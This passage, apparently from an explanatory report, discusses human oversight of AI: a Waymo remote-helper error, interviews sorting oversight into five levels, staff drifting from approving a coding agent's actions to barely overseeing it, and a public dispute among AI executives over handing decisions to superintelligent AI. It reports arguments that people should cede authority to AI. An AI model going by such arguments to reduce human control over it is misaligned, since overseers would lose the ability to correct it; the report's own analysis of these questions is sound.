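Responsibility is less clear in the case of the helper who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The helper's answer, "No", was wrong, but Waymo designed the question, chose what the helper would see and decided how to use the reply. An investigation that looked only at the answer would miss these decisions, which affect every later request.

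Rules that require a human overseer can make this problem worse by ensuring that somebody is always available to blame. A partial remedy is to record who controlled the conditions of each review. If a manager halves the time for each check and an error gets through, the record should include the manager's decision as well as the reviewer's signature.

### What practitioners expect

Companies outside the public sector are already deciding how much control to give up. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Their organisations worked in fields such as telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government. The researchers sorted their approaches to oversight into five levels:

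1. People accept the AI's output without systematic review.
2. People step in after they discover a problem.
3. People review output at set points before anyone acts on it.
4. People monitor the system and step in occasionally.
5. People set the aims and limits, and the system works with little supervision.

Bosch and colleagues found that level 3, a human in the loop, was the usual arrangement. Many practitioners expected to move to level 4, but few had done so, and none described an organisation that already worked at level 5. A bank required a human in the loop for all its AI systems and accepted that this slowed it down. An engineer working on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at first and more freedom for the system as confidence in it grew.

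The same engineer described a team that gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its tests. In a controlled trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The team's confidence in the earlier version was not evidence about the new one. Even with better testing, moving to monitoring is risky because people who only watch a reliable system tend to miss its rare failures.

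In defence, the obstacle to removing the human from the decision may be legal rather than technical. A practitioner in military surveillance said that national law required a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, but expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. If that is right, the requirement could disappear when the military would use autonomous weapons most.

Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation's oversight, testing and technical safeguards should match the authority it gives to AI, because too few safeguards create danger and too many cause needless delay. The proposal is sensible, but they have not yet tested it. They chose their interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, so the results don't show how common each arrangement is.

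The interviews are also better evidence of policy and expectations than of daily behaviour. In Anthropic's records, experienced users of its coding agent often let it run without asking for approval. An organisation could have a human in the loop on paper while its staff, tired of approving requests, have switched to monitoring the system or no longer oversee it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

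In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how far this shift should go. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

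Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that if it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driverless cars, which they think should replace most human driving once evidence shows they are safer. Mills says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made similar remarks about "life-critical" decisions, but also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well.

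Critics see handing control to AI as a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

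Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports in Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses, including using AI to develop its successors without enough human supervision. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

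Amodei then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its original report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

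The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. All these companies sell increasingly autonomous systems, and their leaders all say that humans should stay in control. The companies also compete, so each has a reason to present its position as the safer one.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is helpful, but planning systems can blur it. For example, when a city has too few ambulances, an AI that schedules them also determines which neighbourhoods wait longest, which is a political choice. The city council could set the priorities itself and let the AI work out the routes. Residents would then know whom to hold responsible for the priorities, even if no one approved each journey.

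Keeping the formal power to decide may not be enough. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance, politics and science. A council that no longer understood how its priorities affected waiting times would still have the authority to change those priorities, but would not know how to use it well.
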